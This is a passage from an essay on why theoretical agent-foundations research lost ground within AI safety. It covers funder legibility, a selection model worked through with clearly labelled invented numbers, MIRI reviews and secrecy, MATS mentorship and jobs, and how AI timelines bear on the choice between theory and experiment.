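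A lack of money also explains the timing poorly. Most of the fall in agent foundations' share of technical AI safety had happened by 2023, when MIRI was still paying its team and Tallinn was giving more than a million dollars to other theorists in a single round. Funding probably did more to expand the rest of the field than to shrink agent foundations. A good theorist might still have found a grant, but graduates choosing a field could see many more salaried jobs in empirical research.

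## Why work that is easy to judge crowds out theory

Funders and employers tend to keep supporting researchers who have something to show. Theorists seldom have much to show by the end of a grant, so they may leave the field faster than other researchers even if nobody has anything against theory. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth made this his main explanation for the state of alignment research. The explanation depends on legibility, which is how easily a funder, employer or reviewer outside a line of work can judge whether it is going well.

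### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university. Each gets a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice chooses to work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check its answer. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.

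After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She also sees, correctly, that she is getting nowhere, and she moves to technical governance. Bob has only toy results, but he can show them to people and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders pay him again.

Alice would not do much better by staying. She might work without progress until she burned out, or her funders might notice that she had produced nothing and stop paying her. Wentworth thinks they would be right about her output. But funders can't easily measure whether Bob's work makes humanity more likely to survive, so they reward him for making visible progress on something. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up doing easy work, whether or not it is valuable.

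Even if everyone in this story is honest and sensible, the field loses the person who learned most about the hard problem. It may also lose what she learned, because people rarely write up their failures. One commenter on the postmortem compared this to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wasted a lot of effort on studies that others had tried and never reported.

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but selection would favour them even if they were not. The growth of empirical research and the decline of theory are therefore poor evidence either that empirical research is more useful or that the field has made a mistake.

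He adds a special case in which the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build very capable AI but also needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another has views that, on a generous reading, might permit it. The company adopts the second thinker's views and makes them even more favorable to racing. This kind of selection has little to do with legibility, but a company that chose its strategy this way would probably hire few people to work on problems it had assumed away.

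Wentworth's second mechanism, "flinching away", can operate before a funder is involved. Carol, a newcomer, sees no way to begin on the hard part of Alice's problem, so she turns away from it and justifies this afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is still useful, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the rest. Unlike Alice, who spent several months on the hard problem, Carol never really starts on it, so a more patient funder would not have kept her working on it.

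### The model with invented numbers

Wentworth gives no figures for his selection model, but invented numbers can show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers enter the field, 30 to do theory and 70 to do other research, and each must renew their funding three times. At each renewal, 40 per cent of the theorists and 80 per cent of the others continue.

| Invented example | Theorists | Others | Theory's share |
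|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After one renewal | 12 | 56 | 18% |
| After two renewals | 4.8 | 44.8 | 10% |
| After three renewals | 1.9 | 35.8 | 5% |

About 2 theorists and 36 others remain, so theorists have fallen from 30 per cent of the group to about 5 per cent, though nobody has persuaded anyone to leave theory. The ratio of theorists to others halves at every renewal because theorists are half as likely to continue.

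Now suppose an essay calling for more theory doubles the number of theorists who enter, from 30 to 60, while the number of others stays at 70. After three renewals, about 4 theorists remain, and theory's share is about 10 per cent. Of the 30 extra people the essay attracted, 28 have left. Some of them will probably tell their friends about their experience.

Raising the renewal rate does more than adding entrants because the rate applies three times. Raising it from 40 to just over 50 per cent keeps as many theorists as doubling the entrants did. At 80 per cent, eight times as many theorists remain as at 40 per cent, about 15, and theory keeps its 30 per cent share. Longer grants would also help. A theorist who faces one renewal has a 40 per cent chance of remaining at the end, compared with about 6 per cent for one who faces three.

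A funder could not achieve all of this, because some theorists leave for the same good reason as Alice. If half of the departures at each renewal were like hers, a funder that renewed everyone else could raise the rate to 70 per cent at most. That would leave about 10 theorists and a share of 22 per cent. The funder would also be paying some people whose work would not succeed, because their reports would look much like those of people who only needed more time. In the discussion of Wentworth's postmortem, one commenter hoped that better funding could produce a larger and stronger minority working on the hard problems. Another wasn't sure that any large funder could tell who was really trying to solve them.

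The model is better at explaining why theory's share is low than why it fell. If 100 newcomers arrived in every grant period and the rates stayed the same, the field would settle at 50 theorists and 350 others, a theory share of 12.5 per cent. Faster growth would raise that share, because newcomers who had not yet faced a renewal would make up more of the field. In McAleese's count, however, the whole field grew quickly after 2020 while agent foundations' share fell.

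So something else must have changed. Either a smaller proportion of newcomers chose theory, or the gap between the renewal rates widened. Both are plausible. Bob needs an AI system to experiment on, and researchers had far fewer easy experiments to choose from before capable language models became available. Theorists may have produced as little as before but looked worse beside colleagues who could now produce a paper in a few months.

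### Why theory is hard to judge

Some of the best direct evidence on how a funder assesses this kind of research is a decade old and comes from Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI's priorities were unusual and its work did not always belong to an academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to evaluate it.

Few people had the background for some agent foundations work. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert assessed the paper that reviewers liked best, about a proof-checking system that reasons about itself. The expert estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it required both metamathematics and software skills, which are rare even separately. Universities could train a few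 more such people each year, but mostly taught more fashionable topics. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for this paper, compared with two for each of the other three written papers.

Two of Open Philanthropy's own advisers considered whether the same paper would help make AI safe, but both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality. The outside expert could judge the logic, but Open Philanthropy had asked that person about the paper's significance for standards of good reasoning, not for AI safety. Nobody was in a position to assess both the mathematics and its relevance to AI safety with confidence.

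The two advisers largely agreed that practical AI systems were unlikely to run into this problem with proofs. But one thought the work was about as promising as other safety proposals, and the other thought it was less promising than usual. The first adviser added that anyone who thought the answer was obvious had probably not engaged seriously with the argument in favour. The advisers could not have settled their disagreement by checking the proofs more carefully.

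The paper was also easier to appreciate than most theoretical work. It came with a working program, and one adviser said that many people don't take such ideas seriously without one. Of the five results, it was the only one that Open Philanthropy listed as published in conference proceedings. Two of the others were preprints, one was an unfinished draft, and MIRI had not yet written up the fifth. This paper may simply have been the best of them. But theorists who learned from the reviews would have had a reason to choose projects that produce software, and many conceptual problems are far from ready to be implemented.

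Judging the work also took a lot of effort. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews, studied the agenda at length, and held a day-long meeting with its advisers. It believed that MIRI had put several times as much effort into the process as charities usually do when the charity evaluator GiveWell pays them to take part in a review. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, called the result "a very valuable record" of how experts had responded. Even so, Open Philanthropy was not confident that it fully understood the research. When it renewed its support in 2017, it recalled that the technical quality had been difficult to evaluate. A small fund with hundreds of applicants could not study each of them this closely.

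The review only partly supports Wentworth's model. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some funding partly because its own assessment might be wrong, so a funder can deliberately support work it cannot judge. But MIRI had a long history and senior staff who could spend weeks explaining their work. Someone in Alice's position, with a short grant and no reputation, would have little chance of the same treatment.

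Reviewers of theory also have no benchmark to rely on. Several people discussing the postmortem thought theorists lacked reliable signs that their mathematics would ever be useful. One person disagreed, arguing that people can tell whether ideas make sense by thinking hard about them, and that the field ignores much of the feedback this provides. That feedback may be enough for the theorist, but a funder would have to think just as hard to benefit from it.

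Theoretical results are also often negative. Löb's theorem was important to agent foundations because it showed that a natural design for trusting a successor fails. Alice's months of work ended in a similar discovery, which could save others time but would look like failure in a grant report. Other work may produce nothing for years. One commenter mentioned Darwin and Einstein, who went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another pointed out that funders then have to choose among people with nothing to show and defend the choice.

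Much of the field's work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers can get comments on an idea long before it is ready for a journal. This is useful to other theorists, but an outside funder probably learns less from a popular post than from a paper that specialist reviewers have accepted. In LessWrong's annual review, readers look for posts that have held up over time, but the review comes too late to help a researcher on a six-month grant. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* was published in August 2024 and, according to a note under the post, would not be eligible until the end of 2025.

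One reader of the postmortem suggested that forecasters predict how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years, and that funders who trusted MIRI support anything with an above-average forecast. This would give theory something like a score, but the score would depend on an organisation whose leaders had just lost hope in agent foundations.

### What secrecy added

From 2018, MIRI kept most of its results private, which made it even harder for outsiders to tell whether its theorists were making progress. A researcher who later left MIRI and applied for a grant could have had years of work that reviewers were not allowed to see.

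Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets, and he had the impression that this slowed research significantly. Some people at MIRI disagreed. The secrecy also left him feeling somewhat burned out. There had always been an idea that "something would happen" if MIRI came up with a good enough result, but he was never clear on what. He still thought that some research should be secret, roughly the kind that could lead to dangerous AI capabilities.

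This is only one person's impression, though he had years of experience with both kinds of work. It is compatible with Soares's report that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in private. Privacy may help while an idea is too vague to defend, but do harm once the idea is clear enough for others to find its mistakes.

Confidentiality had made MIRI's research harder to evaluate even before the 2018 policy. In 2016 MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and was keeping it confidential, so Open Philanthropy judged the programme without outside opinions on what proved to be its most persuasive work.

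*A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment as a Field* describes a possible compromise: a central organisation, closed to outsiders, where the best researchers could share ideas with each other without releasing dangerous ones. It says that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role, and suggests that MIRI could house several small teams with different approaches. This might have given the researchers more of the feedback Demski missed, but it would not have helped outside funders judge them, and everyone involved would have depended even more on one employer.

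### Is the easy work a sensible choice?

The postmortem's strongest critic thought Wentworth was mostly describing people who sensibly choose tractable problems, meaning those on which more effort can be expected to bring progress. The critic basically stood by this in a review a year later.

The critic noted that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, for example, once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list of the hard parts. Most people's views of the problem must therefore be wrong, so someone who refuses to be distracted by easier work may spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach. The critic guessed that such stubbornness had done about as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to the many agendas of 2018 that had made little progress since.

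Many of the "core hard problems" are also too vague to work on directly. For instance, nobody knows what happens inside a large neural network, but that observation is not yet a research question. Somebody first has to find a well-defined problem whose solution would help. Mathematicians and engineers routinely do this by making simplifying assumptions or working on easier versions, two of Carol's supposed excuses.

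The critic even suspected MIRI of streetlighting. On this account, MIRI's leaders around 2012 believed that several problems had to be solved, and concentrated on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire for. This is believable, since recruitment was one of MIRI's stated reasons for starting with mathematics in 2013, so some agent foundations research may itself have begun as streetlighting.

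One person who broadly shared Wentworth's view accepted much of this. They agreed that solving whatever is easiest can be a good way for a large, immature science to advance, and thought the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems this way. But they expected it to take a very long time, and alignment has a deadline. They also believed alignment requires an understanding of minds that nobody has begun to form, so small steps from present methods might not produce that understanding soon enough.

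The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critic admitted that choosing by tractability goes wrong when people cannot also choose by relevance, and Wentworth assumes in his model that funders can see Bob's progress but not its relevance. They disagree about how well anyone can judge relevance in advance. The Open Philanthropy reviews suggest that even careful experts find this hard, which supports Wentworth's account of the incentives but not his confidence that he can tell which work is irrelevant.

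They also disagreed about the remedy. Wentworth wanted recruits with more technical knowledge, but the critic thought skilled people respond to bad incentives as everyone else does. The critic proposed making the hard problems easier to study, holding workshops for progress that ordinary conferences would not recognise, and paying researchers more when their results are hard to judge. In the invented example, the higher pay would work by raising the renewal rate.

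Another commenter, Leo Gao, objected that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. He thought that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were useless for building very capable AI, yet AI had advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which 90 per cent of the work was bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work also attracted the most followers. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a paper showing how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out.

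Gao's examples show that a field can ignore its best work for a time and still advance. But the researchers who believed in scale could build a larger model, and eventually anyone could see that it worked. It might not be possible to demonstrate a good theory of trust between agents this way until the systems it concerns exist. Its supporters would also have to stay funded until then, and in the invented example only about one theorist in sixteen lasts three renewals.

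Other readers objected to Wentworth's guesses about why people disagreed with him. One reviewer called this "armchair psychologizing" and their least favourite kind of LessWrong post. Wentworth had apologised in advance for speculating about what researchers were thinking, and admitted it was unfair to them.

When a commenter asked whether people really flinch as Carol does, someone answered that five years earlier researchers would openly say that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would work on something else. Another person, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, legible work. These anecdotes are better evidence that people choose easier problems than of why they do. A researcher who had thought carefully about the hard problem and rejected it would look the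 same from outside. Wentworth also holds that people who flinch can always find another justification, so almost nothing a researcher said in reply could count against his explanation.

This weakness affects Carol much more than Alice and Bob. The selection model depends only on a difference in how often people continue, whatever their motives. A funder could test the model by comparing its own renewal rates for theorists and experimenters, and by asking those who left whether they ran out of money or ideas.

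## Mentors, training programmes and career prospects

A newcomer to AI safety can train for a few months in either theory or empirical research on much the same terms. After training, empirical researchers can apply to several AI companies, institutes and nonprofits, but theorists had very few employers to choose from between 2020 and 2026. Agent foundations also has few experienced researchers who can train others.

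### From first interest to a job

The best-documented way into alignment research is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with established researchers in Berkeley and London. For its summer 2026 programme, a newcomer who could program well might have applied to the "megastream", a large group of empirical mentors who shared one application. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, this stream starts with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations propose projects. Fellows try some of these for about a week, then start on an assigned project. Many get funding and supervision after the programme to finish the work, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Fellows often go on to long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, and some have already worked with their future employer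 during the programme.

A mathematician could instead have applied to work with Abram Demski on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. By default, Demski meets each fellow alone for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting. He aims to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week. He describes an applicant's suitability as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A philosopher with almost no mathematics could be acceptable but would probably struggle to produce proofs, while a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving.

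Both newcomers can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80 per cent of applicants. The theorist probably needs the extension more. MATS says theoretical work usually takes longer than empirical work, and it expects many fellows in its theory track to keep refining their results after the programme. Even among fellows in general, many interviewed for *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* said the extension was often the only time they produced legible work.

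When the extension ends, a fellow who did empirical work may have a paper and several contacts at organisations that are hiring, while a theorist may have a partial result and a reference from someone who has also been short of money, as Demski was after he left MIRI. Until Resolution took on its agent foundations team in 2026, theorists usually went on to a short grant, a university or a different kind of work.

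### How many places there were for theorists

MATS has grown quickly since 2023, but not because of agent foundations. The table combines figures from MATS's report on its summer 2023 programme, the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and MATS's plans for summer 2026.

| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Mentors clearly in agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | no breakdown |
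| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | Vanessa Kosoy |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | Abram Demski |

The winter programme had other mentors who did theoretical work, such as Caspar Oesterheld on game theory and Daniel Murfet on the mathematics of learning. But 52 per cent of the fellows' final presentations were about interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce interpretability's dominance in later programmes. If Kosoy and Demski were the only agent foundations mentors in their programmes, agent foundations' share of mentors fell from about 4 per cent to 1 per cent. These figures are close to its share of technical safety staff in McAleese's count, which was 3.4 per cent in 2023 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. MATS seems to have trained people in roughly the proportions in which technical AI safety already employed them.

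MATS now has a separate theory track. It introduced the track for autumn 2026 with an argument familiar to people calling for more theory, that doing more of today's experiments will not settle some of the hardest questions about agency and trust. One of the track's eight entries, Demski's, is on agent foundations, and two are for the Alignment Research Center. The others include interpretability, the security of AI systems, the moral status of AI, and tools for improving human collective intelligence. Some of these need programmers more than logicians, so the track has fewer places for people who want to study what agents are than its size suggests.

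The way MATS chooses mentors partly explains this. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS considers how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it could bring about a new paradigm if the field needs one. The last criterion should favour theory. But MATS also looks for mentoring experience, and the number of fellows it can take depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. A mentor whose work funders cannot judge is therefore at a disadvantage, even when MATS is willing to take the risk.

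Other programmes have given theorists a start. AI Safety Camp forms part-time teams around projects that their leaders propose, so it can offer theory projects whenever a theorist volunteers to lead one. PIBBSS runs a fellowship that brings people from other sciences into alignment, and Alex Altair's group Dovetail has run one in agent foundations. ILIAD's events let theorists meet possible collaborators but are too short to train anyone. These programmes make it easier to enter the field, but they need supervisors from the same small group, and none offers a permanent job.

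### Why mentors are the narrow point

MATS tries to develop what it calls depth, breadth and taste in its fellows. Depth is expert knowledge of one area, and breadth is familiarity with the rest of the field. Taste is good judgment about research, including which questions to ask, which assumptions to test and when to give up. Students can get much of their depth and breadth from books and courses. Taste is harder to learn this way, particularly for conceptual problems, where no one has yet found the right question.

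Someone training a language model can correct mistakes often, because a method that does not work usually gives bad results in experiments. A beginner in agent foundations can spend months proving a correct theorem that has no bearing on the problem. An experienced theorist might see in the first week that the theorem is irrelevant and explain why, and the beginner can also learn from watching the theorist reject their own ideas. This is the main reason to expect apprenticeship to matter more in theory than in empirical work.

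Evidence from MATS fits this account, though it covers all kinds of research. In a 2024 alumni survey, 72 per cent of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The mentors who added the least value were generally inexperienced or very short of time. According to a summary of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, MATS's 2024 study of hiring, strong conceptual thinkers need long periods of study, debate and immersion in the subject, whereas other kinds of researcher are easier to identify and train. In the winter programme, fellows rated the improvement in their research taste at 1.35 points out of 10, compared with 1.93 for breadth. Self-assessments are unreliable, but good taste is unlikely to develop in a few months.

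When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would give up to take on another fellow, 95 per cent said progress on their own projects. MATS regarded mentor time as its limiting constraint and would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. It accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants that winter, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of theirs.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that agent foundations has four mentors, each takes two apprentices a year, and a quarter of the apprentices stay in the field:

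4 mentors × 2 apprentices × ¼ = 2 new researchers a year.

Agent foundations would have needed about 13 more full-time researchers in 2025 to regain its 2023 share of technical AI safety. Adding two researchers a year, it would take six and a half years to close this gap, even if nobody left and the rest of the field stopped growing. If each new researcher began to take two apprentices three years after joining, it would take five years. Either doubling the number of mentors or keeping half of the apprentices instead of a quarter would double the number of new researchers each year. Keeping more apprentices may be easier, because it takes years to produce a mentor, while a funder can create a job for a trained apprentice fairly quickly.

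Mentors in empirical research can take on many more people. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. If only a quarter had stayed in the field, he would have added 15 people, as many as Arb Research names across agent foundations and the areas closest to it. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into a month of remote training and kept ten. For summer 2026 he planned to start with about 32 in a five-week online programme. The announcement, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), went to a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, many of whom have the background that agent foundations needs.

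One LessWrong commenter doubted that mentors are scarce, arguing that programmes like MATS would be less popular with mentors if they were, and that many researchers would gladly spend half an hour a week training someone. The ratio of fellows to mentors at MATS supports this for AI safety as a whole. It was four to one in summer 2023, and MATS planned for little more than one to one in 2026, though some of the new mentors share projects. Agent foundations did not benefit much from the growth in mentors, because most of the new ones work on something else and theorists without a salary have less time to mentor.

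### Are the trainees qualified?

John Wentworth thinks that even good mentoring cannot replace years of technical study, so he wanted recruits at the level of a physics postdoc rather than undergraduates from effective altruism clubs. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he added that a doctorate in physics gave people more general technical skill than one in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning.

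A critic reviewing the postmortem a year later wrote that Wentworth was wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows. Someone replying from MATS's side had already said that only about 20 per cent of fellows in the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates. They added that AI safety student groups were only the sixth most common source of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

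The published figures mostly support the critic on this point. In summer 2023, 88 per cent of MATS fellows had at least a bachelor's degree and 13 per cent had a doctorate. The following winter, 28 per cent had a doctorate or were studying for one, and another 30 per cent had reached master's level. Wentworth's description of a field recruited mainly from undergraduate clubs does not fit MATS, though he was talking about the whole field.

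But the same figures show that most fellows had much less training than Wentworth was asking for. In winter 2023–24, about 70 per cent had not started a doctorate, and only 10 per cent had finished one. The summaries do not separate physicists and mathematicians from people with machine learning degrees, a distinction that matters a great deal to him. Counting degrees also cannot show how many fellows could make progress on the hard problems.

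The people who run theory streams seem to disagree with Wentworth about how much preparation applicants need. One MATS stream, on heuristic arguments (a theory of how to estimate mathematical quantities without a full proof), requires the mathematics of a strong undergraduate. Another, on the mathematics of learning, is aimed at theorists with research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. In the track as a whole, an applicant's background counts for less than evidence of hard formal work. These are requirements for starting under supervision, so Wentworth could still be right that people need years of study before they can lead such research. If he is, ten weeks with a mentor can help a trained mathematician choose better problems but is not enough to make a programmer a theorist.

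### What employers wanted

MATS's 2024 study of hiring divided researchers into types. "Iterators" are good at advancing an established line of research, usually through experiments. "Connectors" are strong conceptual thinkers who can link theory to practice, and "amplifiers" make other people more productive, for example by managing them. The table shows which types ranked first and second for each kind of organisation in MATS's interviews.

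| Where the researcher would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Conceptual thinkers appear only in the last row, where there is no employer to pay a salary. Universities valued them too, according to the summary of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Funders of independent research told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but would prefer more proposals on a few existing directions, which offered little encouragement to newcomers with new theories.

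A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A single founder with a new idea may create an organisation that hires twenty iterators, so low demand for connectors does not mean they have little value. This is a fair criticism of using the study to decide whom the field needs, but it does not help a newcomer who needs a job, because most people cannot plan on founding an organisation.

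Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including interpretability, control and model welfare, but none for the theory of agency. Google DeepMind comes closer with its Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses mathematical models of cause and effect to study agents' incentives. Evaluation institutes such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute mainly need people who can test existing models.

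Pay does not differ between the two routes during training. In summer 2026 every MATS fellow was due to receive $15,000 for twelve weeks (equivalent to about $65,000 a year), plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. The computing budget is more useful to fellows who run experiments. In an earlier survey, alumni said they would have come for $2,160 a month on average, and 35 per cent said they would have come for nothing. The survey could not include people whom low pay had kept away. Many people will accept a modest income for one summer if they expect a good job afterwards.

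The difference becomes large after training. AI companies pay researchers much more than nonprofits usually can, often partly in shares, and normally hire them without a fixed end date. A theorist on a short grant has no such security, and even a permanent post at a nonprofit is not safe, as MIRI's team discovered. Even in the mostly empirical winter 2023–24 cohort, more fellows named funding as an obstacle to an alignment career at the end of the programme than at the start, while fewer named a lack of mentorship.

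### Where alumni went

MATS had supported 446 fellows by the time applications opened for summer 2026. About 80 per cent of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent had co-founded an organisation. These organisations include Timaeus and Simplex, which both do theoretical work on how neural networks learn and represent the world, so some theorists have created jobs when they could not find them.

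In a 2024 survey of 72 alumni, MATS found that 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment and 29 per cent did alignment research independently. People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. If the combined 78 per cent also applied to apprentices in agent foundations, the four mentors in the illustration would add about six researchers a year instead of two. But MATS has not published separate figures for its theory streams, and theorists may well be overrepresented among those working independently.

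Individual cases are less encouraging. One respondent was doing "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team, which MIRI ended in June 2024. In the discussion of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, named five alumni whose empirical agent foundations research at MIRI he would have liked to see continue: Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa. All five had found mentors and an employer, so the work did not stop because they lacked training or had not been recruited. Barnett moved to technical governance, as Wentworth's imaginary Alice did. Gillen later announced Resolution's agent foundations team.

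Another respondent had taken a postdoc in an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. Someone like this might return to theory if a job came up, but until then they wouldn't be included in any count of people who do it for a living.

### If it does not work out

An empirical researcher who leaves AI safety can usually take the same skills to another technology company. MATS screened some applicants in winter 2023–24 with a general programming test, and 40 per cent of those it accepted got a perfect score. Twenty-one per cent said that without MATS they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment that winter, so a year in AI safety carried little risk for them.

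Theorists have general skills that are useful in finance, software and universities, which all employ good mathematicians. But few employers need an expert in the tiling problem, and someone who has spent three years on it may have no software or published papers to show them. Theorists can protect themselves by choosing a subject that also involves experiments. The MATS stream on the mathematics of learning, for example, seeks people who are willing to run them. This choice is sensible for each person, but it makes them a little less likely to work on the conceptual problems that only theory can address.

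A doctorate could give theorists the time they need, since it usually comes with several years of supervision and funding. One commenter on LessWrong recommended using such a period to learn a subject deeply before trying to produce results. Another thought that only universities could train good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, and considered MATS impressive but tiny. The same commenter added that many academics willing to supervise AI safety students were leaving for industry.

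Even good forum posts do little to help someone get an academic job. Appointment committees mainly look for journal or conference papers, and even among fellows leaving MATS in winter 2023–24, more than 60 per cent saw their publication record as an obstacle. The MATS stream on the mathematics of learning also looks for publications by default when selecting fellows, so someone who has written only for LessWrong may have trouble even before applying for academic jobs.

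Academia is most open to theorists who can present their work as game theory, logic or learning theory. Vincent Conitzer's group shows that universities will support research on how AI systems might cooperate, and MATS encourages its theory fellows to write for academic venues as well as for alignment researchers. Someone still trying to work out what an agent is has more difficulty, because a thesis committee or journal will probably want a well-defined question. They may have to build a career on a different problem first and return to agent foundations once they have a permanent post.

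## Whether those who stayed away had good reasons

A shortage of jobs and mentors can only deter people who wanted to do theory. Many who heard the calls thought that theory would come too late, or that experiments were a better way to make AI safe. Others followed the judgment of MIRI, which knew agent foundations better than anyone and had lost hope in it. The quality of these arguments is easier to judge than how many people each one persuaded.

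### The deadline

A researcher who believes that superintelligence is three years away and a useful theory of agency is fifteen years away should work on something else, unless people can delay superintelligence or an unfinished theory would still help.

The people calling for theory mostly agreed that it would be slow. In 2022, Soares thought that work like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would take about a century at its existing pace. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* starts from the premise that people have to learn how to aim AI before they build unaimed superintelligences. Its author no longer believed that people could finish alignment first, barring some unusually impressive feats of theory.

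Estimates of the time left range from a few years to more than two decades. Resolution, the nonprofit that took on much of MIRI's former team in 2026, wrote that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, and gave two to three years as an example of a short timeline. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median expert estimate of 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

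These forecasts concern slightly different things. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a demanding test but still short of superintelligence. It has also written that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Even so, different definitions probably can't explain the whole gap between three years and twenty-four.

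About twelve years passed between Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on the tiling problem and the first sketches of a theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. A newcomer who took up an equally hard problem in 2026 and progressed at the same pace would have first sketches in 2038. That is too late on the first two forecasts and twelve years early on the third. The deadline argument is therefore close to decisive for people who accept either of the first two forecasts and weak for those who accept the third, but few newcomers can check which forecast is right.

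The choice also depends on how much one more person would add. Suppose an extra theorist is worth *T* if theory has enough time to mature and nothing otherwise, while an extra experimenter is worth *E* either way. If the chance of having enough time is *q*, theory is the better choice when *qT* > *E*. This means *T* must be more than twice *E* if *q* is 50 per cent, and more than ten times *E* if *q* is 10 per cent.

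One participant in the debate about Wentworth's postmortem argued that ordinary safety research was valuable but far less neglected than theory, so an extra person added much less to it. With so few people working on theory, an extra person could plausibly add two or three times as much there, but ten times is a lot to claim for research whose practical value is still in doubt.

The deadline can also move. MIRI now campaigns for a long halt, which would make slow research useful again. In the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, its author ranked regulation far above both theoretical and practical safety research. That regulation would ban superintelligence at least until there were strong guarantees of its safety. Somebody would then have to work out what such a guarantee looks like, which is close to the purpose of agent foundations. But someone who thinks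 a halt is unlikely has little reason to plan a career around it.

Jeremy Gillen, who works on agent foundations at Resolution, accepts most of the deadline argument but does the research anyway. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race above technical safety work. He still sees value in trying to "chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment". He also wants his team to stay curious about agency for its own sake, because he thinks researchers without that curiosity easily drift away from the questions that are most deeply confusing.

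Gillen believes that most other AI safety research would not help much in a short race either, which weakens the argument for preferring experiments because time is short. But a newcomer who agreed with him might well go into policy, so his position better explains why a committed theorist stays than why anyone new should join.

### What deep learning seemed to prove

In his 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that nearly all progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition. He expected people to align neural networks in the same way. He called alignment a machine learning problem and was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would help solve it. He was also sceptical of Paul Christiano's more mathematical research, although he described Christiano as the most respected alignment researcher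 in most circles.

Aschenbrenner was not satisfied with the experimenters either. AI companies planned to improve on human feedback step by step, and then to use AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. He thought this was the closest thing to a plausible plan, but found it embarrassing to depend on because it relied so much on improvising. He wanted researchers to work out which methods might still work when people can no longer supervise a system, and then test those methods on existing models. His example was a method for detecting whether a model is honest without relying on human judgments of its answers.

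Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had come to a similar view of MIRI's programme in 2017, though he was more sympathetic to it. He assessed the part called "highly reliable agent design", which tries to give a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. If people had little other alignment research to use, he thought, a mature version would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI. He then halved this to about 10 per cent. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and that if this worked, MIRI's theory would add little.

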